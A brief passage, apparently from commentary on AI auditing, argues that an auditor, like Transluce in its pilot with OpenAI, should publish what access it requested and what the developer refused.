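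Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The fictional auditor should insist on the same right. Then, if the developer withheld the 50,000 discarded rows, readers would at least know that the auditor had asked for them.
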